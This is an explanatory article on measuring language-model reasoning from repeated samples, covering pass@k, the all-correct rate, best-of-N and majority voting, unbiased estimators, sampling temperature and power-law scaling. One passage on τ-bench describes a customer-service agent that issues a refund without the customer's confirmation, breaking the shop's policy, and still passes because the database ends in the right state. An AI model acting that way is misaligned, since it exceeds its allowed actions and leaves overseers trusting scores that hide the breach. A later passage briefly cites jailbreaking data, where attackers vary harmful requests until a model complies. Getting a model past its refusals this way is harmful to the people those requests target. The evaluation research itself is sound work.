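# Pass@k and best-of-N: measuring a model's reasoning from repeated samples on a limited compute budget

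## What the measures count

A language model asked the same question several times tends to give different answers, some right and some wrong, so its ability on a set of problems has no single obvious score. An evaluator can report the average success rate of an attempt, pass@k (whether at least one of k attempts succeeds), best-of-N (whether the one answer that some procedure picks from N attempts is right), or the all-correct rate (whether all k attempts succeed). Majority voting is a common form of best-of-N. Published results in mathematics, programming and customer-service tasks use all four measures. Scores computed from the same attempts can differ by fifty percentage points.

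### Why answers vary between runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different method, an arithmetic mistake, or a different final answer.

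A setting called temperature, written T, controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those values at T = 1. The probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and repeated runs give essentially the same text. This limit is usually called greedy decoding.

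Evaluators choose the sampling temperature according to how many attempts the measure allows. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used a temperature of 0 when the model had one guess per problem and 0.7 when it had 100. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that the best temperatures for one small model were 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100. A higher temperature makes each attempt somewhat less accurate, but it also makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one needs to succeed.

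Many papers report the accuracy of a single greedy answer. This differs from the average accuracy over samples and is often further from what users see, because deployed systems usually sample, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*. Some commercial models do not let the evaluator set the temperature. For OpenAI's o1 series, Liu and colleagues had to report the average accuracy of 20 sampled answers in the greedy accuracy column.

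### The grader and the success probability

Every score also depends on a grader, the procedure that marks an attempt right or wrong. For school mathematics, the grader typically compares the final answer with a reference answer and ignores the working, so some solutions pass with flawed reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues note. For code, it runs unit tests, small programs that check the output on chosen inputs. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval set for this purpose, with 164 programming problems and an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

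An attempt can also be a whole conversation. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a model plays a customer-service agent that talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's or airline's database. The grader compares the final state of the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. A bad attempt can still pass if, for example, the agent breaks the shop's policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm, but leaves the database in the right state.

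With the model, its settings and the grader fixed, each problem has a success probability p, the chance that the grader marks one sampled attempt correct. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that p is a fixed, unknown number for a given task, and that only the outcome varies randomly between repeated attempts. Another model, or the same model with different tools, will have a different p on the same task.

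Within one test, p can vary greatly from problem to problem. Chen and colleagues give the success probabilities of their 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, on three HumanEval problems. Codex has p = 0.9 for adding 1 to every element of a list, p = 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and p = 0.005 for writing a function that undoes a simple cyclic encoding of a string. All the measures below summarise a list of such probabilities, but they are sensitive to different parts of it.

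### Five definitions

Average accuracy is the share of correct attempts among n samples of a problem, averaged over problems. If c of the n samples are correct, the formula for one problem is

c / n

Avg@n, also called mean@n, estimates the average of p. This average is also pass@1, which *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes as "the expected correctness of that single attempt", so avg@n reflects typical use. The n affects only the precision of the estimate. Avg@8 and avg@80 estimate the same number, but avg@80 has less noise. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of 30 competition problems per benchmark and used the avg@80 ranking as the standard for judging other ranking methods.

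Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, averaged over problems. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and what remains is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k measures reach, meaning which problems the model can solve at all within k tries, so changing k changes the quantity itself. For the three HumanEval problems, pass@10 is practically 100%, 84% and 5%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a correct solution counts "even if that correct solution is rare". *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one sample solves. "Independent" means that the model makes each attempt without seeing the earlier ones or their marks. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators estimate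 pass@k from a finite set of samples, using a formula that has its own pitfalls.

The all-correct rate, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k independent attempts are correct, averaged over problems:

p^k

Pass^k measures reliability as the rate at which all k attempts are correct. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where a system that succeeds only sometimes is of little use. It can separate models whose other scores are closer. Liu and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, DeepSeek R1 solved 81.1% of a set of mathematics problems and QwQ-32B-Preview solved 72.7%. When all 16 attempts had to be correct, the scores fell to 69.5% and 40.1%, which widened the gap from about 8 points to 29. Liu and colleagues also defined a general measure that requires at least a chosen fraction of the k attempts to be correct. It gives pass@k when that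 fraction is near zero and pass^k when it is one.

Best-of-N is the accuracy of the single answer that a selector picks from N attempts without seeing the reference answer, averaged over problems. Write s for the selector's score of an attempt y, and g for the grader's mark, 1 or 0. The formula for one problem is then

g(y\*), where y\* is the attempt among y₁, …, y_N with the highest s(y)

The measure is the average of g(y\*) over repeated runs of the whole procedure. The selector is often a reward model, a second model trained to score better responses higher, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the procedure with a reward model as the selector. Best-of-N measures how well a system would perform for a user if it made N attempts and showed one.

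Majority voting selects the most frequent final answer among N attempts and scores that answer. With a₁, …, a_N for the final answers, the choice is

a\* = the answer a for which the count of attempts with aᵢ = a is largest

Majority voting, labelled cons@N (for consensus) or maj@N, scores the most common final answer among N samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for sampled chains of reasoning in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. Voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on grade-school word problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Voting needs no second model, but a program must be able to compare the final answers, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than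 essays or code. Like best-of-N, it measures what a deployed system could deliver.

Of the five measures, only pass@k uses the reference answer to choose among attempts, since it counts a problem as solved if the grader finds any correct attempt. Best-of-N and majority voting choose an answer first and use the reference answer only to grade it. Average accuracy and the all-correct rate involve no choice. The distinction matters little when the grader is also available during use. For example, a user can run a proof checker to find which of a thousand formal proofs is valid. Brown and colleagues observe that better coverage in such domains translates directly into better performance. For word problems, their coverage figure assumes an oracle that recognises the right answer.

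The formulas must be applied to each problem before averaging, because they are not linear in p. The three HumanEval problems have an average p of 35.8%. Putting that average into 1 − (1 − p)^10 gives 98.8%, while the true pass@10 over the three is 63.1%, because a high p on the list problem does not make the string problem easier to solve. For reliability, averaging first gives an estimate that is too low. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, and 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25% for success on all eight attempts, since the model solved some tasks nearly every time.

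Average accuracy does not determine the other scores, so the ranking of two models can depend on the measure. Suppose model A solves every problem with probability p = 0.5 on each attempt, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B has the higher average accuracy, 60% to 50%, and the higher all-correct rate for eight attempts, 60% to 0.4%. Model A has the higher pass@8, 99.6% to 60%.

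### Four problems, eight attempts each

This example illustrates all the measures on one set of samples. A model makes eight attempts at each of four problems, and the grader marks 8 correct for problem A, 4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 13 of 32 |
| Average accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 40.6% |
| Pass@8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
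| All-correct rate, k = 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Best-of-8, selector always right when it can be | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Best-of-8, selector always wrong when it can be | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Majority voting, with the wrong answers described below | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The best-of-8 score depends on the selector. Any pick would be right on problem A and wrong on problem D, so the choice of selector affects the score only on B and C. A selector that picks at random scores 40.6% on average, which equals the average accuracy, and one that scores lower is worse than not selecting. The selection gap is pass@8 minus the best-of-8 score on the same samples. It is the share of problems on which the model produced a correct answer but the selector picked a wrong one.

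The majority-voting score depends on which wrong answers agree with each other, and the row of correct counts does not show this. Suppose that on problem B the four wrong attempts give one answer twice and two others once each. The correct answer then wins by four votes to two. On problem C, suppose three attempts share a wrong answer and four more are wrong in four different ways. The shared wrong answer then wins by three votes to one, and the majority-voting score is two problems out of four.

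The same right and wrong marks can give a different voting score if the wrong answers agree in a different pattern. If the four wrong attempts on B all agreed, the vote would tie, and breaking the tie at random would lower the expected score to 37.5%. If instead all eight answers on C differed, the correct one would win the random tie-break one time in eight, giving an expected score of 53.1%. The range can be much wider on a single question. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider 20 stored answers, 8 of them correct, and a vote among 9 drawn at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if all the wrong answers are the same and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A log of right and wrong marks is enough to compute average accuracy, pass@k and the all-correct rate, but not, in general, the result of a vote.

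### Where the names come from, and a trap in them

Pass@k comes from code generation. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translates line-by-line pseudocode into C++ programs, and reports its "success rate at B". The system could compile B candidate programs and run them on public tests, but it had to submit one final program that passed both the public tests and a hidden set. With 100 trials the success rate reached 44.7%, against about 25% for the system's first translation. Chen and colleagues credit this work with the pass@k metric, but their version doesn't require submitting a single program. It counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples passes the tests. By the definitions above, the 2019 success rate is closer to best-of-N with the public tests as selector.

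The name best-of-N is older than its use for reasoning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) uses it for a procedure that samples N summaries, scores them with a reward model and keeps the top one. Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to problems with right and wrong answers. They trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct, and used it to pick the highest-ranked of 100 sampled solutions to each word problem. With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that answered once. They did not call the method best-of-N, and *V-STaR* (2024) later called it "Best-of-k". Cobbe and colleagues gave the name "test@N" to the share of problems solved at least once in N guesses, which is pass@N.

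"Best of N" is easy to misread because it can also mean that the grader picks the best attempt. Chen and colleagues explain pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the unit tests. Current software still uses "best" in this sense. In AgentScope's *Monitor Metrics Reference*, the manual of a training toolkit, "best@4" is the best accuracy value across four runs of a task. When each run is either right or wrong, that is pass@4, and no selector is involved. On the four problems above, a "best@8" of this kind would be 75% whatever selector the eventual product used.

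Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem. Chen and colleagues then drew 100 samples per problem. Choosing the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%. Both could be called "the best of 100 samples", but only the 44.5% is best-of-100 as defined here. Readers can tell which measure a published result uses by checking whether the selection method had access to the reference answer or the hidden tests.

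Most authors who write "majority" mean plurality, where the largest group of matching answers wins even with fewer than half the votes. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) states this explicitly and breaks ties at random. *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the evaluation tool AISBench, instead defines cons@k as the share of problems on which more than half of the k samples are correct. This stricter score can be computed just from whether each sample was marked correct, and it cannot exceed the plurality score as long as all correct attempts count as the same answer. In the example, problem B has exactly four correct attempts out of eight and fails the strict test, so cons@8 is 25% under AISBench's definition and 50% under the usual one.

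## Estimating pass@k from a finite set of samples

If a problem's success probability p is known, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, but an evaluator only has a set of graded attempts. The simplest estimate is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. It is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues proposed making more than k attempts at each problem and reusing them, and their estimator is now the usual choice.

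### The unbiased estimator

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k.
2. Grade the samples and count the correct ones, c.
3. For each problem, compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).
4. Average the results over the problems.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It equals 0 when b is larger than a.

The formula comes from counting groups of samples. Eight samples contain C(8, 4) = 70 different groups of four, and each group is one way a run of four attempts could have gone. If exactly one of the eight samples is correct, 35 of the groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%. In general, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) groups contain no correct sample.

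The probability that all k samples in a given group fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected fraction of groups containing only failures is also (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true pass@k, though a single estimate can still be well off.

Computing the two binomial coefficients separately can cause numerical trouble. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100, and C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58. Their code multiplies small factors instead. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022), a survey of code generation, writes the same calculation as

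1 − (1 − k/n) × (1 − k/(n − 1)) × … × (1 − k/(n − c + 1))

with one factor for each correct sample. The result is 1 whenever n − c is less than k, and 0 when c is 0. The factors have a simple meaning. A random group of k leaves out the first correct sample with probability 1 − k/n. If it does, it leaves out the second with probability 1 − k/(n − 1), and so on. With four correct samples out of eight and k = 4, the product is 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5 = 1/70.

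The evaluator has to fix n in advance, because stopping at the first success would bias the estimate upwards. On a problem with p = 0.5, for example, c/n would average 69%. The value of n can differ between problems as long as it is at least k.

### Why the plug-in formula is too low

A shortcut is to replace p with the observed success rate c/n, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. The table shows the results of both formulas for the four-problem example, with eight samples per problem and k = 4.

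| Problem | Correct samples | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 4 | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| C | 1 | 50.0% | 41.4% |
| D | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 62.1% | 58.8% |

The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing k samples with replacement from the pool of n, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Real attempts are all new, so the unbiased formula uses draws without replacement. On the same samples, the plug-in estimate is never higher than the unbiased one.

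The bias also follows from the convexity of the failure probability (1 − p)^k in p. An observed success rate below p raises the estimated failure probability by more than a rate equally far above p lowers it. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a problem with p = 0.5, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The plug-in formula gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two successes. These outcomes have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

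This error shrinks slowly as n grows. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remains even when n is more than five times k. With p = 0.01, k = 100 and n = 500, the plug-in estimate averages about 60%, while the true value is 63.4%. A model can therefore seem to improve just because someone sampled it more often. This would matter when comparing papers, since n varies a lot between them. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the evaluation of the code model StarCoder used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models available only through an API. At k = 1 both formulas reduce to c/n, so the bias disappears.

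The plug-in estimate of the all-correct rate, (c/n)^k, is biased upward, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves. The unbiased estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples that contain only correct ones. In the four-problem example at k = 4, the unbiased estimator gives 25.4% and the plug-in estimate is 26.6%. On average, plug-in formulas therefore underestimate a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts and overestimate its chance of solving it every time.

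In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the plug-in formula's problem was bias, and the unbiased estimator had, if anything, slightly more variance at first. Some papers misdescribe the problem as variance. *QuestA* (2025), which trains models on mathematics problems with added hints, rejects the plug-in formula for its "excessive variance". Milletarì and Kundu warn against confusing bias with variance in estimates of the all-correct rate too. A standard error measures how much an estimate varies around its own mean, so a biased estimator can have a small standard error and still be wrong.

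### How many samples to draw

Estimating pass@k takes at least k samples. With the minimum, n = k, the formula just checks whether any sample is correct, and the estimate has the noise described above. A larger n reduces the noise quickly. For a problem with p = 0.2, going from n = 4 to n = 8 cuts the variance of the pass@4 estimate by 59%. This is more than the 50% cut from averaging two separate groups of four, because the formula uses all 70 possible groups of four.

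A common rule is to draw at least twice as many samples as the largest k. *QuestA* follows this rule, as did Chen and colleagues. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, treats two to four times k as sufficient. For MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems, it calculates worst-case margins of error of 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points in its two settings. The margins widen with fewer problems, so with the same n and k, they would be nearly six times as wide for a 30-problem mathematics competition, or about 8 to 11 points. These margins account for the randomness of the attempts but not for the choice of problems.

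One set of n samples yields estimates for every k from 1 to n, which is how papers draw whole pass@k curves. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the errors along such a curve are correlated, because all its points share the same samples. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that the estimates are precise. The estimator is undefined for k greater than n.

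### Temperature and top-p

The sampling settings change p, and with it every score. On a single problem, pass@k rises whenever p rises, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. More varied attempts help on that problem only if more of them are correct. The greater variety of attempts at high temperatures therefore does not fully explain why the best temperature for a set of problems tends to rise with k.

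Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows how the best temperature for a whole benchmark can still change with the number of attempts. In one example, half the problems are easy and half are hard, and t is a temperature setting between 0 and 1. Raising t from 0 to 1 lowers p from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy problems and raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard ones. The best t is 0 for one or two attempts, 0.32 for three, and 0.67 for ten. With many attempts, the easy problems are nearly certain to be solved anyway, so the gain on the hard ones matters more. Moving from t = 0 to t = 0.67 raises pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0% but lowers pass@1 from 42.5% to about 37.5%.

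The best temperature often rises with the number of attempts, but it can also fall. In Jeong's second example, 80% of the problems are hard and benefit strongly from a higher temperature. The best setting is t = 1 for one attempt and t = 0.72 for three.

Measurements on real models fit this account. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. They found two kinds of problem. If the greedy answer is correct, p starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises, but if it is wrong, p starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls.

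Average accuracy can hide differences in pass@k between sampling temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over 1,024 samples was nearly the same across temperatures, while its pass@1,024 differed. The model solved some hard problems at one temperature but not at another. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 60.0% with 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6, and 73.3% when samples from all temperatures between 0 and 1.2 were pooled.

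The pooled score used about twelve times as many samples for a gain of four problems. Orly and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the number of attempts fixed. The best mixture of temperatures beat any single fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to k, so tuning one temperature is enough for most evaluations.

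Very high temperatures are a poor choice for small k. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 on two small models against its own method, which varies the first token of the reasoning. The high temperatures occasionally matched or slightly beat that method at pass@64 but noticeably lowered pass@1.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token and rescales the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, while a top-p of 1 removes nothing. Discarding unlikely tokens prevents many careless errors, but it also rules out any solution that needs a discarded token, however many attempts the model makes.

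Published settings reflect these different aims. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of how training changes a model's internal components, uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with 4 to 64 samples per problem. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports pass@100 as well as pass@1, so it sets temperature and top-p to 1.0 to encourage diversity.

An evaluator who reports both small and large k can use the same temperature for every k or tune it for each one. Tuning shows the best the model can do at each budget, but the curve combines several systems instead of describing a single one. The evaluator should tune on problems outside the scored set, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result.

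### Attempt length and independence

The token limit on each attempt also affects p, since a model that runs out of tokens before answering usually fails. Decugis and colleagues allow between 8,000 and 30,000 tokens. Raising the limit can only help attempts that would have hit the lower one, and those attempts then use more compute.

Temperature can affect accuracy partly by changing how many answers hit the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B whose weights had been compressed to 2 bits each. With greedy decoding, 26.2% of its answers hit the limit, often because the text got stuck in a loop. At temperature 0.6, only 13.2% did, and accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. Such heavy compression is unusual, however.

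The estimator assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success probability p. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes methods in which the model reflects on its earlier attempts or repairs its code after seeing test results. The share of problems such a method solves within k steps is still a valid score, but the evaluator has to measure it by running the whole process. Shuffling the steps and counting groups of k would be meaningless because each attempt depends on the ones before it.

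With a different formula, pass@k can also be estimated for independent attempts by different systems. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for coding agents, estimates the chance that at least one of k different agents succeeds when each makes one attempt. It multiplies the agents' observed failure rates and subtracts the product from 1. If one agent succeeds in 4 of 8 runs and another in 1 of 8, the estimate is 1 − 4/8 × 7/8, or 56.25%. Unlike the plug-in formula it resembles, this estimate is unbiased, because each failure rate comes from a separate set of runs and no run can be drawn twice. The same method works for one model sampled once at each of several temperatures.

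### Why the curve often follows a power law

On a single problem, the failure rate (1 − p)^k falls exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.5, ten attempts leave a failure rate of about 0.1%. The average failure rate across a benchmark often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in k divides it by about the same factor. Brown and colleagues observed this pattern in repeated-sampling experiments.

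A mixture of four difficulty levels is enough to produce it. Suppose that 67.5% of the problems have p = 0.5, 22.5% have p = 0.05, 7.5% have p = 0.005 and 2.5% have p = 0.0005. Each group has a tenth of the previous group's p and a third as many problems. The table compares this benchmark with one where every problem has p = 0.349, the average p of the mixture.

| k | Failure rate, mixed benchmark | Failure rate, identical problems |
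|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 7.1% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | practically 0 |

Up to k = 1,000, each tenfold increase in k divides the failure rate on the mixed benchmark by roughly 3 to 4.5. At k = 100, the two hardest groups make up 10% of the problems but account for 98% of the failures. As each group is solved, most of the remaining failures come from a smaller, harder group. After k = 1,000 no harder group is left, so the failure rate drops exponentially.

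Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general result. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across problems. If f(p) behaves like A × p^(b − 1) near p = 0, for positive constants A and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ A × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) does not depend on k. The left side nearly equals the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, once pass@k is close to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires a density of this form near zero.

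*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives how the average failure rate falls as the number of samples k grows. This rate is the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p) over all p, where f(p) is the density of problems with single-sample success rate p. For large k, only values of p near zero contribute much, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp) and f(p) is close to A × p^(b−1). Substituting z = kp then gives an average failure rate of about A × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

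The exponent b measures how quickly the failure rate falls as k grows. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b = 1 and the failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved and 99 leave 1%. With b = 0.5, more problems have p near zero, and doubling k removes only about 29% of the remaining failures. If p is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, no problem has p near zero and the failure rate falls exponentially.

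Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. As the number of attempts grew, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law when averaged across problems. They also used data on jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many variations of a harmful request until a model complies. The average failure rate followed a power law for most models, but for Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests.

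The evidence for the shape of the tail is partly indirect. A problem with p far below 1/n usually shows no correct samples, so the data show how many such problems there are but not how their success probabilities are distributed. Schaeffer and colleagues had to fit a curve to this region. They suggest that benchmark designers create the tail by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty, and that researchers may be more inclined to report power laws than less regular patterns.

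A real benchmark can follow a power law only over a limited range because it has a finite number of problems. If some problems have p = 0, the curve levels off below 100%. Wu and colleagues saw such a plateau with Qwen3-4B on the 2025 AIME, where increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at one temperature yielded valid solutions to no additional problems. Kazdan and colleagues found that a curve fitted at small k can reflect a temporary trend that is replaced by a slower one at larger k. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n samples per problem do not in general determine pass@k beyond k = n, even with an unlimited number of problems.

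## Picking one answer: how best-of-N and majority voting are scored

Best-of-N cannot exceed pass@N, because a selector can only return an answer the model has produced. Pass@N keeps rising as N grows, but best-of-N often levels off and sometimes falls, and the size of the gap depends on the selector.

### Selectors and what they need

Selectors differ in the information they use.

| Selector | What it needs | Which attempt it picks |
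|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers that a program can compare | One with the most common answer |
| Reward model | A model trained to score solutions | The one with the highest score |
| Reward-weighted vote | Comparable answers and a reward model | One whose answer has the highest total score |
| Test execution | Runnable tests other than the hidden ones used for grading | One that passes |
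| Model as judge | A language model prompted to assess attempts | One that the judge accepts or prefers |

These selectors can pick different answers from the same attempts. Suppose three attempts end in 12, with reward scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Two end in 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and one ends in 20, with a score of 0.9. A majority vote picks 12, and a reward model on its own picks 20. The weighted vote picks 15, because its scores add up to 1.3, compared with 0.9 for 20 and 0.8 for 12.

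Voting helps only if attempts often give the same answer. *GRACE* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables and groups candidate answers by features such as type and shape before counting votes. In 63.9% of its 263 selection decisions, no two candidates agreed. Voting was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for a random pick. Voting also works less well when a question has several correct answers, because they split the vote, a problem reflected in the title of *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026).

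For open-ended text, a program can group samples by meaning and return a representative of the largest group. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested this method and two simpler ones. None of them did better than a single sample on open-ended text, because the samples varied too little for the choice among them to matter.

### Estimating best-of-N from a pool of samples

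The direct way to measure best-of-N is to sample N attempts, pick one, grade it and repeat. This uses a lot of compute, because each repetition takes N new attempts and gives only one graded answer. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a question-answering model that browses the web, gives an unbiased estimator that reuses one pool of n samples for every N up to n. Like the pass@k estimator, it averages over all groups of N samples in the pool.

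The evaluator ranks the n samples by selector score, with rank 1 for the highest. In any group, the selector picks the member with the best rank. It therefore picks the sample of rank r when the group contains that sample and the other N − 1 members all come from the n − r samples ranked below it. The probability of this is

C(n − r, N − 1) / C(n, N)

The best-of-N estimate for the problem is the sum of these probabilities over the correct samples. For example, four samples with N = 2 give C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs.

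| Rank | Correct | Pairs in which the selector picks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3 of 6 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 of 6 |
| 4 | No | 0 of 6 |

Best-of-2 is 2/6 + 1/6, or 50%, the same as the average accuracy, since two of the four samples are correct. Pass@2 is 83.3%, because only one of the six pairs contains no correct sample. The selection gap is 33.3 percentage points. Larger groups are more likely to include the wrong sample at the top of the ranking, so best-of-3 falls to 25% and best-of-4 to 0%, while pass@3 and pass@4 are both 100%.

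If several samples have the same score, as often happens with pass-or-fail tests, the evaluator can replace each one's correctness mark with the average over the tied samples. This gives the expected result of breaking ties at random.

The formula works only if a sample's score doesn't depend on the other samples in its group, so it doesn't apply to voting or to a judge that compares attempts. For these selectors, the evaluator can draw many random groups of N samples from the pool and run the selector on each. Brown and colleagues used 100 groups for each N. When N is close to the pool size n, the groups share most of their samples, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty and falls to zero at N = n.

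The score used to pick an answer should not also be used to evaluate it. If two answers are equally good and their scores contain independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the higher score overstates the answer's quality by about 0.56σ on average. *WebGPT* therefore used one reward model to pick answers and another, trained on separate data, to evaluate them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same estimator and similarly separates selection from evaluation.

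When the same noisy judge both selects and grades the answer, the evaluator can hold back some of the judge's scores for grading. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, prove that K independent scores per candidate allow an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses fewer than K of them, but not in general for one that uses all K. In that case, scoring the winner once more gives an unbiased estimate. Grading against a reference answer avoids the problem, since the grade then doesn't depend on the selector's noise.

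### The selection gap in repeated sampling

Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 how large the selection gap can become by drawing 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models on school mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Coverage kept rising over most of this range, even for much weaker models. Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

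The word problems lack the automatic checks available for formal proofs and programs, so Brown and colleagues compared a majority vote, a reward model and a reward-weighted vote as ways to choose an answer. On 128 competition-style problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from 42 to 57 percentage points.

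Majority voting gains little from going from 100 samples to 10,000 because the added coverage comes from correct answers that appear perhaps once in a thousand attempts, too rarely to change which answer is most common. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same samples and found that the model solved an average problem on 27% of attempts but almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Majority voting accuracy stayed near 43%.

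A better selector could have picked correct answers from these samples more often. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, and judged more than 90% of them valid. The correct answers therefore mostly came from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses, so a selector able to follow the reasoning would have had a basis for picking them.

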